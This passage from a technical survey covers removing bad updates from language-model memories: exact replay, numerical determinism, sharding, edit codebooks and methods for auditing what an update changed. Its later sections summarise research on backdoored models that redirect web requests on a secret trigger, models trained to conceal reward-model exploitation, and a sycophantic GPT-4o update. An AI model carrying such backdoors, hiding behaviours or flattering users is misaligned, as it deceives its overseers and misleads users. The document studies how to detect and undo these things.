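To remove some examples, the system copies the text store without them, loads the latest snapshot from before any of them appeared, and reruns the log from that point. Wherever the log lists a removed example, the system inserts a dummy text that adds nothing to the loss, so the remaining examples keep their original places, seeds and learning rates. The loss is a sum over the batch because, with an average, removing one example would change the weight of the others.

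Abdullah X compared each replay with a separate run that started from the same snapshot and gave the unwanted examples zero weight, but still had access to the full text store. The weights and optimizer state matched exactly in every test. The largest test removed a random 5% of the examples from a Pythia model with about 2.8 billion parameters. Another removed 400 of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. A Pythia model with 160 million parameters matched after each of four removals, in which the unwanted examples came early, in the middle, late or at random. The two runs in each comparison shared most of their code, so a bug there could have affected both in the same way.

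The small model also shows why the operator has to define "without the unwanted data" precisely. A developer could remove the unwanted examples and move the later ones up instead of leaving blanks. This uses the same remaining examples but changes which ones share a batch, and it can change the number of steps. The resulting weights differed from the replay's in all four cases, by a distance of 1.9 to 3.2. Abdullah X reports these distances only as proof that the weights differ, since either version could be the right target depending on the purpose.

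Replaying a session without the brochure means either removing its text or leaving a blank in its place. If the neural memory processes text in chunks of 64 tokens, removing the brochure can shift every later chunk boundary in the session. Leaving a blank keeps the boundaries, but forgetting and momentum would still act during the blank, so the memory would lose some older content. The reference memory, in which the brochure's updates never happened, would keep that content. *Unlearning at Scale* addresses a similar choice when every example in a training step is unwanted. Its replay skips the whole step, because the optimizer can change the weights even when the gradient is zero.

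An exact replay may not visibly change the model's answers. The original fine-tuned Llama model gave the correct answers about the removed authors an average probability of 0.168, and the replayed model gave them 0.167. The fine-tuning may have taught the model very little about these authors, but Abdullah X didn't test it before fine-tuning and so couldn't tell. In the pump case, the assistant could still say "five years" after an exact replay if another document in the log contained the same mistake.

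### Getting the same numbers twice

Bit-exact replay is difficult because computers round numbers to a limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

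A server processes requests from several customers together as a batch, and the size of the batch can affect the order in which the chip adds numbers. The same request can therefore produce slightly different numbers at busy and quiet times, even if the model always picks its most probable token. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) cites an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 answers to one prompt came out in 80 different versions, all identical for the first 102 tokens. When the lab used software whose results don't depend on the batch, all 1,000 answers were the same.

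These tests measured text rather than changes to a memory, but a memory's keys and values come from the same kind of calculation. A replay on a lightly loaded server could therefore produce slightly different weights from the original run. If the assistant writes its own answers back to memory, a small rounding difference could also change a word and everything that follows from it.

One solution is to reproduce the original conditions. *ScaleRLT* (2026) reports exact replay in all 167 of its main text-generation tests when the replay used the same batches, step schedule and low-level software as the original. To do this, a service with thousands of users would have to record which requests ran together and rerun them together, including requests unrelated to the memory.

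The alternative is to make each result independent of the batch. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that existing modes for doing this took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as normal operation. Its own method took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long and, with fixed random seeds, reproduced generated text bit for bit on models with up to 70 billion parameters running on four chips.

*DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that making the gradient calculation for attention repeatable can reduce its throughput by up to 37.9%, although the paper's scheduling method recovers part of the loss. The slowdown matters most for designs like that of Tandon and colleagues, in which gradients pass through attention layers to reach the weights that change. It matters less for a Titans memory, which computes its gradient from its own small network.

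In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X reset the random number generators before every batch, turned off settings that let the software choose a calculation method while running, and used the same chip and software versions throughout. Every run used a single chip, so the results don't show that exact replay works when several chips share the training.

An operator who only wants to remove the five-year figure can probably tolerate small rounding differences. Exactness is more useful for auditing. If a test replay should match the live memory exactly, any mismatch means that something went wrong, such as a missing record or the wrong software version. If the operator has to allow for rounding, a small unlogged update could go unnoticed.

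### How far back a replay has to start

The computation needed for replay depends mainly on how early the first unwanted update occurred. In the pump example, only update 4,000 of 5,000 is bad, so the operator has to replay only the last fifth of the run.

The cost rises quickly when the unwanted updates are scattered. Suppose m of them occur at random points. They divide the run into m + 1 stretches, which are equally long on average, and the operator can keep only the first stretch. The share they have to replay is therefore about

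m / (m + 1)

On average, the replay covers half the run with one unwanted update, 95% with 20, and 99.5% with 203. Abdullah X's formula assumes a snapshot immediately before the first unwanted item, so hourly or daily snapshots make the replay slightly longer.

The measurements fit this pattern. In the 2.8-billion-parameter test, the first of the 1,013 unwanted examples appeared almost at the beginning, so the replay took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original run. When the unwanted examples all came late in the small model's run, the replay could start from a later snapshot and repeat only 41% of the steps. *Unlearning at Scale* shows that replay can be exact, but not that it takes little compute.

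For a neural memory, the worst case might be a customer who has used the assistant every week since launch and wants all their contributions removed. The operator would have to replay almost the entire history, including everyone else's updates. Splitting the memory into separate parts would shorten the replay, because only the affected parts would need it. The operator can also save work by processing removal requests in batches. Twenty single removals at random points would take about ten full replays if the operator handled them one by one, but less than one full replay if it handled them together. But the unwanted material would stay in use while the requests accumulated.

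### When the bad memory influenced later inputs

Replay reruns the logged inputs, but some of them might never have existed without the bad update. *Who Taught the Robot That?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) tested how much this matters with simulated robots that keep learning after deployment. This setting is closer to a neural memory than ordinary fine-tuning is, although the robots are learning a skill and their whole control network changes.

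In each simulation, three users took turns correcting the robot, and the system retrained it after each user's session. The users disagreed about things like which gap in a wall the robot should use. The log recorded who made each correction and when, what the robot would have done on its own, and the random seed and number of training steps. It also included a copy of the robot's control network from before each session. Because the users were computer programs, Pathak and Krishna could rerun the whole deployment without one of them and see how the robot would have turned out. A company can't do this with real customers, because they would have to repeat several weeks of conversations.

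When users corrected the robot by taking full control, replay left it no further from the target than reruns that differed only in their random seeds. In the simpler of the two tasks, mixing the same remaining corrections together and training on them in one pass left the robot about 30% further from the target than those reruns. The gap was the same size in a control experiment where no user's corrections could depend on another's. It arose mostly because the original order was lost, and replaying whole sessions in a shuffled order was also less accurate.

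Replay failed when users only nudged the robot, because the log then recorded a mixture of the user's preferred action and the robot's own. With a 30% nudge, 70% of the recorded action came from the robot, which the removed user had helped to train. Replay repeated the training on these mixtures, and the result was 1.5 to 1.7 times as far from the target as random variation would explain.

Pathak and Krishna then rebuilt each correction during the replay by adding the user's logged nudge to what the replayed robot would have done. This helped only partly, because the removed user had also influenced which situations the robot got into, and therefore which situations the other users corrected.

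Replaying logged updates could also restore an error if the logged text began as the assistant's own draft. Suppose a faulty memory leads the assistant to mention a false five-year warranty in a reply, and an employee corrects the tone and saves the result. The log would list the employee as the source, and replaying the saved text would put the false figure back into memory. Regenerating the draft with the corrected memory would remove the figure from that reply, but not from any later question that a customer asked because of it. A safer option is to leave out every later input that used an answer from the affected memory, though this would also discard some good material. The operator can do this only if the system logged those answers.

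Logging keys and values instead of text can cause a similar problem even when the original documents are independent. In some designs, the memory's contents help determine later keys and values, so those logged after a bad update contain traces of it. The operator has to recompute them from the text.

### Keeping data in order to delete it

Replay requires keeping the inputs, which is a problem when the rollback is meant to erase someone's data. If a customer asks a company to delete a private letter that the assistant read, the log may still contain the whole letter even after the memory is rolled back.

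The system in *Unlearning at Scale* deals with part of this problem by using a dummy in place of each removed example during replay, so it needs only the example's identifier and not its text. But the identifier stays in the log, and it could reveal personal information if it contains a name or an account number. Abdullah X suggests replacing identifiers with coded markers that only someone with a secret key can link to a person.

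Every snapshot saved after the letter arrived also contains some of its influence. If the company saves one an hour and receives the request three weeks later, it will have about 500 of them. It could save new snapshots during the replay and then delete the old ones, but *Unlearning at Scale* tested only single requests, not this kind of cleanup. Abdullah X also does not claim that replay satisfies the right to erasure under European data protection law, and proving that erasure took place is a separate problem.

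A company could avoid some of these difficulties by deleting all logged inputs after, say, 30 days. But if it discovered a bad update 60 days after it was made, it would no longer have the first 30 days of inputs to replay. It could still restore an old snapshot, but it would permanently lose what the memory learned in those 30 days. How long to keep the log therefore depends partly on privacy and partly on how late the company expects to discover mistakes.

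### Effects outside the memory

Restoration and replay change only the neural memory. If the assistant saved the false "five-year warranty" in a text note before the rollback, it could read the note afterward and write the error to the neural memory again. The operator has to find and correct such notes before the rollback.

A rollback also needs to account for the intermediate results that many models cache to avoid reprocessing earlier text, because results cached before the rollback can reflect the old memory. The model that Chen and colleagues ran on a phone has both a recurrent memory and an attention cache. When its software restores an earlier memory state, it also cuts the cache back to the same position.

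Pathak and Krishna measured the effect of overlooking a copy of a removed user's data. In one test, they continued training the existing robot without the unwanted user. A habit that all the remaining users opposed fell to 15% of its original strength and stayed there, because the system was still training on the removed user's old corrections. Deleting those corrections brought it down to 2%.

OpenAI faced a similar limit when it rolled back a sycophantic update to GPT-4o. It noted that users' saved memories, which ChatGPT stores outside the model, had in some cases made the sycophancy worse. Restoring the earlier version improved later answers, but it couldn't reverse any decision someone had already made on the model's advice.

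In the pump case, the company would need a record of which version of the memory produced each answer. It could then find the customers who were told "five years", tell them about the mistake, and decide whether to honour the longer warranty for those who had already bought a pump.

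## Designing the memory so that updates stay separate

Replay can take a long time because, in a single shared memory, every later update may depend on the bad one. Developers can limit this before launch by deciding which updates may change which weights. A bad update then affects only its own part of the memory, so the operator has to repair only that part. Most of the evidence on such designs comes from image classifiers and from fine-tuned or edited language models, not from memories written during use.

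### One adapter per user or source

The simplest way to keep updates separate is to give each user or source its own adapter and freeze everything else. In the pump case, the supplier's documents would change only the supplier's adapter, and the operator could remove the five-year figure by deleting it. The removal is exact unless the assistant has also stored its own answers about the pump in another adapter. Deleting the adapter also removes the correct information the supplier provided. To restore it, the operator can replay the supplier's correct documents into an empty adapter, which takes much less time than replaying everybody's updates.

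Keeping updates in separate weights doesn't always make them independent. In ByteDance's Cortex, each write trains only newly added weights and freezes the earlier ones, but the model that generates the questions and answers for the eleventh write already contains the first ten. To prevent forgetting, Zhang and colleagues can also mix in questions from earlier writes, with fresh answers from the current model. If the fourth write stored the false warranty, the eleventh may have been trained on it too, and deleting the fourth would leave that copy in place.

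### Shards and slices

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) introduced SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training. SISA divides the training data into shards that don't overlap and trains a separate model on each, without sharing gradients between them. To answer a question, it combines the models' predictions by majority vote or averaging.

The developer further divides each shard's data into slices. The model trains on the first slice, saves a checkpoint, trains on the first two slices, saves another, and so on. To remove an example, the developer goes back to the last checkpoint saved before training on the example's slice and retrains that one model without the example. The removal is exact because neither the checkpoint nor the other models were trained on the example. Bourtoule and colleagues also tried training a controller to decide which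 models to trust, but the gain was modest and the controller might need retraining after a removal.

With S shards, a single removal takes about 1/S of the usual retraining. Slicing speeds this up by at most another factor of 1.5 on average. Each stage repeats all the earlier slices, so the last stages are the longest, and every removal has to redo them. A memory that reads each input only once would do better, because replaying from a random point repeats only half the run on average.

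Suppose the company splits the assistant's memory into 100 shards and assigns each update to one of them at random. After 5,000 updates, each shard has received about 50. The brochure caused update 4,000, and only about 10 of the 1,000 updates after it went to the same shard. The operator has to replay those 10 instead of all 1,000.

Now suppose that 100 of the 5,000 updates are bad and that they are scattered at random. The chance that a given shard escapes all of them is

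(1 − 1/100)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

About 63 of the 100 shards contain at least one bad update. Replaying those shards from the beginning, without the bad updates, requires rerunning about 3,070 updates. If each shard has its own snapshots, the operator can start each replay just before that shard's first bad update. Applying the replay formula to each shard then shows that the operator must rerun about 37% of the whole history, compared with 99% for an undivided memory.

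A set of 300 bad updates would affect about 95 shards and remove most of the saving. This fits the experiments of Bourtoule and colleagues, in which SISA stopped saving time above about three removal requests per shard.

Random assignment is a poor choice when bad updates tend to come from the same place. If all 100 bad updates came from one supplier and each supplier had its own shard, the operator would need to replay only that shard. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest grouping the users who are most likely to request deletion into small shards, although they warn that this could make the model's predictions less fair.

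Sharding reduces accuracy because each model learns from less data. On simple image tasks, accuracy fell by more than 5 percentage points once there were more than 20 shards. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, top-five accuracy (how often the right answer is among the model's top five guesses) fell by an average of 16 points with majority voting and 12 with averaging. The loss was much smaller when training on every shard started from the same pretrained model. With this pretraining and 10 shards, accuracy on a 100-class task fell by about 4 points for the top guess and by less than 1 for the top five.

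Voting causes a further problem for a memory that stores individual facts. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020) tested whether an attacker could tell if a five-shard SISA system had been trained on a particular example, and suggests that averaging reduces each example's influence on the final answer. This helps privacy, but if only one shard of 100 stores the pump's warranty terms, the other 99 can outvote it. A sharded memory therefore needs a way to send each question to the right shard, for example by supplier. Each shard also needs its own momentum.

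### Switching off layers instead of retraining

*Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues, 2024) modifies SISA to work with low-rank adapters. In its method, S³T, each slice of a shard's data has its own adapter layer. The first slice trains an adapter in the model's last layer. The first two slices then train one in the layer before it while the first adapter stays frozen, and so on. If an example in the third slice must be removed, the developer switches off the third adapter and all later ones. The first two adapters were not trained on that example, so the model can keep running without retraining.

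This would lose most of the shard's learning whenever the deletion was in an early slice. S³T therefore trains several versions on the same slices in different orders. With four slices, the orders might be 1-2-3-4, 4-1-2-3, 3-4-1-2 and 2-3-4-1. After a deletion from slice 1, the last version keeps its training on slices 2, 3 and 4. After a further deletion from slice 2, the third version keeps its training on slices 3 and 4. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues proved that, if deletions are equally likely everywhere, using more orders than there are slices doesn't let the system handle more deletions before it needs full retraining.

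The slice-by-slice training reduced accuracy only slightly. A Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters scored 51.6% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 51.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. In one set-up with eight orders, S³T handled 1.6 times as many deletions as SISA before it needed full retraining. For a series of 1,000 deletions from an image classifier, SISA took 2.8 times as long as S³T, and retraining after each request took 25 times as long.

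The guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data, so if the base model learned the same fact during pretraining, it keeps that knowledge. Switching off an adapter also discards the good examples in the affected slice, so the result is free of the bad example but isn't the reference memory. The rotated orders also require all the data at the start. A memory that learns from conversations can't learn Thursday's material before Monday's, although the operator could train the other versions later from the log.

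### Edits as separate entries

Some model editors store each correction as an entry in a list, called a codebook, and leave the model's weights unchanged. In *Aging with GRACE*, Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022) attach a codebook to one layer of a language model. Each entry has a key, a value and a radius. The key is the model's internal representation of the question it got wrong. The value is a list of numbers, trained so that the model gives the corrected answer when the value replaces the layer's usual output. If a new question's representation falls within the radius of its nearest key, the model uses that entry's value. Otherwise it answers as it would have without the edits.

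Hartvigsen and colleagues write that "edits can easily be undone" because an operator can detach and inspect the codebook. This is true for the model's own weights, which never changed. However, they did not test removing single edits, and the entries are not fully independent.

Suppose the codebook already has a correct entry for a second pump, with a radius of 3. A false correction about the first pump then arrives, at a distance of 2 from that entry and with a different answer. GRACE keeps the two apart by setting both radii to 1, half the distance between them. If the operator later deletes the false entry, the correct one keeps its radius of 1. Some rewordings of the question about the second pump would then no longer retrieve the right answer, although they did before the false correction.

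When a new edit has the same answer as a nearby codebook entry, GRACE enlarges that entry's radius instead of adding a new one. In one test, 1,000 edits to a small question-answering model needed only 137 entries, an average of about seven edits each. Deleting an entry because of one bad edit could therefore remove several good ones. The operator can avoid this by logging every edit and radius change, then rebuilding the affected part of the codebook without the bad edit.

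After the 1,000 edits, the small model scored 0.96 out of 1 on the edited questions. Its score on its original test fell from 0.72 to 0.69. Looking up entries made it 1.32 times slower on average.

### Masks that limit each edit to some of the weights

*MEMOIR* (Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2025) stores edits in a side memory, an extra matrix that starts at zero and adds its output to that of one layer. In Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, the matrix has 14,336 columns. For each edit, the system makes a mask that selects 4,096 columns and trains only those. The mask depends on which internal features the question activates most strongly, so similar questions produce similar masks. The system compares the mask of each new question with the stored masks. If the best match shares at least 40% of its columns, the model reads the columns of that edit. Otherwise, it ignores the side memory.

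An operator could delete the stored mask for the false warranty, and the system would no longer match a question about the pump to that edit. But the weights would still contain the edit's effects, and some of the same columns would still be used for other edits. After 1,000 edits, each column has taken part in an average of about 286 of them, so the operator can't clear the columns without affecting other edits. Exact removal requires replaying the later edits in the side memory. This is easier than replaying updates to a whole model, and the later edits would get the same masks because all the layers before the side memory are frozen.

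The masks work well for their intended purpose, preventing edits from overwriting one another. After 1,000 edits, the model's accuracy on the first 100 was nearly 0.90, compared with 0.71 for AlphaEdit, the next best method tested. After 15,000 edits, it scored 0.87 on the edited questions, 0.78 on rewordings of them, and 0.98 on a measure of whether unrelated answers stayed the same.

### Memory layers with a million slots

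*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) uses a layer with a million slots, each with a key and a value. For each token, the model reads only the slots whose keys match best, 32 for each of four parallel lookups. Training every slot that an input touches still causes forgetting, because some slots serve general purposes such as grammar. The method therefore ranks slots by how much the model uses them on the new text compared with ordinary pretraining text, and updates only the top 500.

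To test this, Lin and colleagues taught 1,000 facts in sequence to a model with 1.3 billion parameters, then measured its score on a separate set of general questions. The score fell by 11%, compared with 71% when they trained a low-rank adapter and 89% when they trained all the weights. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds slots of this kind to pretrained models and also reports little forgetting, so developers may not need to build a new model to use them.

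Both papers tested forgetting, not deletion, but the design would make auditing easier. The log could list the 500 slots that the brochure changed and their old values, and the operator could restore those values. Whether that exactly removes the brochure's influence depends on what the later updates did.

If slots were chosen at random, a later update would have about a 22% chance of changing at least one of the brochure's slots. An update about the same pump would be far more likely to do so. Lin and colleagues found that a question and different phrasings of the same fact typically share between 100 and 500 slots, so two documents about one product will probably use some of the same slots.

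A later update can also depend on the brochure's slots without changing them, because every slot the model reads affects its output. The model can read tens of thousands of slots while processing a batch of text, and even 10,000 chosen at random would almost certainly include some of the brochure's. Unrelated documents should overlap with the brochure less than this, because the ranking favours slots that ordinary text rarely uses. If the log records reads as well as writes, the operator can list the updates that read or wrote the brochure's slots and replay those first.

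Lin and colleagues warn that optimizer features such as momentum and weight decay can interact with sparse updates in unexpected ways, and their model forgot less when they switched to plain gradient steps. A developer who added such slots to Titans would have to apply its momentum and forgetting only to the slots in use.

### Clearing a row after every write

*Learning with Unlearning* (Vahedifar, Bozorgtabar and Zhang, 2026) describes an image classifier with a memory that changes during use and a built-in rule for deleting classes from it. The fast-weight memory is a matrix with one row for each class, such as "cat" or "truck", and each row affects only the score of its own class. For each batch of images, the system makes its predictions with help from the memory, then writes its most confident guesses back. After a request to delete a class, the system sets that class's row to zero after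 every write, because a later image that the network mistakes for the deleted class could fill the row again.

This guarantees that the memory adds nothing to the score of a deleted class. It doesn't remove what the main network has learned about the class, which the system handles separately.

The method works because the developers know in advance which row belongs to which class. A false statement like "the warranty is five years" has no row of its own. If a language model's memory had one row for each word it can produce, clearing the row for "five" would suppress the false statement and every true one containing that word. Clearing the row for "years" would also suppress the correct answer, "two years".

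Results from the main network support the same conclusion. Vahedifar and colleagues scored each weight by its importance to the data to be kept and to the data to be deleted. Only 0.06% of the network's weights mattered mainly to the deleted data, while between 59% and 95% of the weights in use served both. On CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, the edited networks classified none of the images from a deleted class correctly, like networks retrained without it. When the request covered only a subclass, whose images share a label with others that stay, the two edited networks still classified 50% and 74% of the deleted images correctly, compared with 23% and 24% after retraining. A false fact about one pump, among many true facts about pumps, is more like a subclass than a whole class.

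### What a memory gains from sharing

The overlap that makes deletion difficult also lets a memory generalize to new questions. Wang and colleagues measured this by changing how MEMOIR chooses its masks. They also tested GRACE on the same Llama 3 model with the same 1,000 edits.

| Method | Score on the edited questions | Score on rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| GRACE, separate entries | 1.00 | 0.37 |
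| MEMOIR, unrelated masks for similar questions | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| MEMOIR, standard masks | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| MEMOIR, only the strongest features | 0.87 | 0.82 |

With unrelated masks, the model answered questions correctly in their original wording but usually failed when they were reworded. Putting every edit in the columns for the strongest features helped with rewordings but made edits overwrite one another more often. The standard masks apply a fixed shuffle to the strongest features, which spreads the edits out while giving similar questions similar masks.

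Wang and colleagues tested rewordings of a single fact, but drawing a conclusion from several facts requires more sharing between updates. Hartvigsen and colleagues acknowledge that a GRACE edit doesn't update other facts that follow from it. If an edit changes the latest pandemic in the United States from swine flu to COVID, the model doesn't learn that swine flu is now the second-to-last. Similarly, if three customers each report that a pump fails in cold weather and each report is stored in its own adapter, the reports are never combined. A shared memory could learn from all three that the pump has a problem with cold.

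Strict separation also uses up a network's capacity. Vahedifar and colleagues compared their system with methods that reserve some of a network's weights for each task and then freeze them. These methods showed no forgetting when each image was labeled with its task. But as tasks accumulated, they could freeze the entire network and leave no room for new learning.

Keeping the parts separate has smaller drawbacks when a frozen base model supplies the general knowledge and the parts only add to it. This probably explains why S³T lost so little accuracy, and why SISA lost less when its shards started from a pretrained model. Product details such as warranty terms are therefore well suited to separate entries or adapters, or to an external database of facts that the language model queries.

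Skills are harder to keep separate. Lin and colleagues want agents to become better programmers by learning from many attempts, and that improvement can't be attributed to any single attempt. A company could keep new or untrusted material in separate adapters for a few weeks and train the shared memory only on what passes review. During that time, it could remove a bad document by deleting or rebuilding one adapter. Once the document has entered the shared memory, exact removal would again require replay.

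## Finding out what an update changed

To review untrusted material before it enters a shared memory, the operator needs to know what the memory learns from it. The update log contains the source text but doesn't show how much of it the memory kept, and a text can have side effects that nobody would expect from reading it. The operator therefore has to examine the weights or the answers they produce. Nearly all the methods for doing this come from work on fine-tuned or edited language models.

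### Comparing answers and probabilities

The simplest method is to ask the assistant a fixed set of questions before and after the update. In the pump case, the set might include the warranty question in several wordings and some questions about unrelated products, to catch side effects. The operator should compare probabilities as well as answers. Suppose the brochure lowered the probability of "two years" from 90% to 55% and raised that of "five years" from 4% to 40%. An assistant that always gives the most probable answer would still say "two years", but one more misleading document could change its answer to "five years".

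*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect changes to a model from its token probabilities. The method sends the model the single letter "x" and records the log-probabilities of the most likely next tokens. These vary slightly between identical requests, so the method averages ten requests and tests whether the averages before and after an update differ by more than chance.

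Tests on 290 altered versions of five models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, compared three ways of detecting a change. Each method's score was the chance that it would rate an altered model as more changed than an unaltered one, so guessing would score 0.5. Checking log-probabilities scored 0.915, checking answers to 100 algebra questions scored 0.878, and comparing longer written answers scored 0.670. The log-probabilities could reveal a single step of fine-tuning. At one commercial model's prices, checking them every hour would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for the algebra questions.

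The operator can use this test to detect a change, but not to identify what changed. All three methods had difficulty with low-rank adapters, so they might also miss a write to a small memory module.

### Finding changes nobody thought to ask about

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) uses output scores to find the subject of a change when it isn't known in advance. The method runs the original and fine-tuned models on 1,000 passages of ordinary web text. At each of the first 30 positions in a passage, it subtracts the original model's score for every possible next token (the logit, which the model later converts into a probability) from the fine-tuned model's score, and records the 100 tokens whose scores rose most. It then counts how often each token was recorded across all 30,000 positions and lists the 100 most frequent.

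The method works because fine-tuning affects predictions even on unrelated text. A model that has learned about baking may give "cake" a slightly higher score everywhere, though not high enough for the model to write the word. The method still found relevant tokens when the training mixture contained twice as much unrelated text as fine-tuning text. An AI agent that investigated the models also identified the subject of the fine-tuning more accurately when it had the list of tokens.

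A second version sorts the tokens into groups that tend to rise together. Kocher and colleagues tried it on a model that had learned false facts about cake baking and comments in Python code. One group contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained mostly coding words. A third was almost entirely fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents.

A harder test used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters that had learned 52 false claims about reward models, the systems that score a model's outputs during training. One claim was that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, even when it is inappropriate. The model was then trained to conceal what it had learned, but the list still included tokens related to about a third of the claims, such as "chocolate" and "Kotlin" (a programming language). The list also depended on the text the models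 read. For example, words for colours, which related to a claim about answers in Spanish, appeared when the models read Spanish or multilingual text.

Diff Mining requires the scores of both versions and a shared tokenizer, but no access to the weights. In the pump example, it might list "warranty", "pump" and "five". The operator would still have to question the assistant to learn that it now says the warranty lasts five years. Running both versions on product manuals would probably work better than running them on general web text.

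### Checking one fact without an earlier copy

If nobody saved the memory before the update, the operator can try to judge from the current model whether a fact is original. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) introduced this task, using four editing methods to change facts in two older language models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. It then trained a simple classifier on the models' internal states and their 1,000 highest next-token probabilities. The classifier needed only 126 examples.

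Accuracy depended heavily on the editing method. The study measured it with F1, which falls with both missed edits and false alarms and was about 50% on models without edits. F1 reached 98% for ROME, which directly changes weights in a middle layer, but was as low as 53.6% for MEND, in which a second network calculates the weight change. ROME makes a model unusually confident of the new fact, whereas MEND also raised its confidence in unedited facts. A classifier that detected edits to one model also worked on a version fine-tuned to follow instructions, but the study assumed that the auditor knows which editing method to look for.

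Every fact a neural memory has learned since release is an edit, including the correct ones. A detector of edits might show that a figure such as "five years" came from the memory rather than the model's original training, but it couldn't show that the figure was false. Inferring what the model said before the edit is a separate problem.

### Reading the weights

The operator can also examine the delta directly, without running the model on any text. The delta of a layer is a large table of numbers, and singular value decomposition breaks it into simple parts, ordered from strongest to weakest:

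ΔW = σ₁a₁b₁ᵀ + σ₂a₂b₂ᵀ + …

Each part has a direction b in the layer's input, a direction a in its output, and a strength σ. When the input points along b, the change adds output along a, scaled by σ.

If the memory is a single matrix M, one write under the delta rule has only one such part. The write adds (v − Mk)kᵀ, so b is the direction of the key k and a is the direction of the correction v − Mk. If the delta covers 64 tokens, it can have up to 64 parts, and when the tokens' keys overlap, each part mixes several writes.

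The directions are lists of numbers. To connect them with words, researchers use the model's last step, in which it compares its internal state with a stored vector for every token in the vocabulary and gives close matches high scores. Scoring a direction *a* the same way shows which tokens the change affects most. But the sign of *a* is arbitrary, so the scores can't show whether those tokens became more or less likely.

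In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) tested whether an AI reviewer can use this information. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. The backdoor in this test made a small code-writing model send web requests to an address ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test".

A script summarized each weight change on one page with two tables. The first listed tokens that matched the strongest directions in every layer. For the second, the script took tokens from the answers to six example tasks and passed each token's vector through the last feed-forward layer, once with the old weights and once with the new. The table listed the tokens whose scores rose most. On the page for a backdoored update, the row that pointed to the backdoor showed that the update raised the score of "invalid" at "test", which none of 22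 clean fine-tunes did.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read the page, the example tasks and a short statement of what the update was supposed to change. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models, correctly describing the change in all 40, and 7 of 320 clean ones. When Bulut removed the rows that showed the backdoor, it flagged none of the 47. When the statement permitted the redirect, it flagged only one. In a small follow-up with a one-billion-parameter model, Astra flagged all 9 backdoored versions and none of 27 clean ones.

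The summary seems to have contributed more than the reviewer did. A short script that looked for a new word in a web address also caught 40 of the 47, though with 26 false alarms, and the difference in overall accuracy could be due to chance. The page cannot show the trigger, and in three of the models the directions it used accounted for only 15% to 19% of the change to a typical layer's feed-forward output matrix, by squared size. The reviewer noticed 6 of 15 models that added a web request and none of 12 that altered a single character in an address.

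Bulut also gave the same reviewer a page listing tokens that the update had made at least twice as likely. The comparison came from having both versions of the model read the six example tasks with their answers, without the trigger.

| Models reviewed | Flagged from the weights | Flagged from the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, all layers fine-tuned | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
| Clean, all layers fine-tuned | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
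| Backdoored adapters | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Clean adapters | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

The gap in the first row could be chance, but the gap for adapters could not. These adapters changed only attention layers, so the table for the last feed-forward layer was empty. An operator would do better to start by comparing outputs, because that took only twelve passes through a model. Neither method was tested against an attacker who knew about it and tried to evade it.

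### Training a model to describe its own change

A list of tokens still needs interpretation. It would be more convenient if the model could generate a description of what it had learned, but simply prompting it for one rarely works. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models to generate these descriptions with a method called Diff Interpretation Tuning.

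Researchers produced 4,760 small adapters, each of which made a model bring up a particular topic, such as the NBA, but only when the prompt contained a secret code. They then trained one further adapter on 4,660 of these adapters, so that a model carrying both the original and the further adapter would correctly answer the question "What topic were you trained on?" An AI judge scored the answers for the remaining 100 on a scale from 1 to 5. A model with 4 billion parameters scored 4.76 with the further adapter and 1.21 without it. Guessing the topic from the model's replies to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38.

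The method also worked on a second task, when Goel and colleagues trained a new adapter to give the headline behind a set of news stories. But the adapter for topics scored only 1.08 to 1.25 on headlines, and the adapter for headlines did no better on topics. An adapter they trained to name the secret code instead of the topic failed in all 100 cases on each of the five models tested.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made the approach more general by using a larger model and more varied examples. They tested it on 56 models that had learned to hide a worrying behaviour. An investigating agent could make up to ten guesses about each model, and its guesses included the right answer 59% of the time with the new adapter, compared with 53% with the next best tool. However, the adapter often reported behaviours it had been trained on even when a model did not have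 them, so an operator would have to confirm each report with ordinary questions.

Shenoy and colleagues also tested their adapter on the 70-billion-parameter model with 52 false claims. The model admitted to 16 of the 52 behaviours with the adapter and 2 without it. Diff Mining found a similar share, a third, but gave only related words. Even with the adapter, the model never stated its overall aim of exploiting reward models.

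Operators of a memory module will often be looking for unintended side effects of an update. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, studied such effects in 213 fine-tuned models that other people had published. They measured whether each model had become safer or riskier than its original in 13 categories of harmful request, then trained an adapter to report the change. On new models and new categories, their best version correctly answered "safer", "unchanged" or "riskier" in 56.3% of cases for one family of models and 51.9% for the other. Always giving the most common answer from training would have been correct in 48.4% and 51.0% of cases, respectively. Such reports are too unreliable to be the only basis for approving an update.

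### What is different in a neural memory

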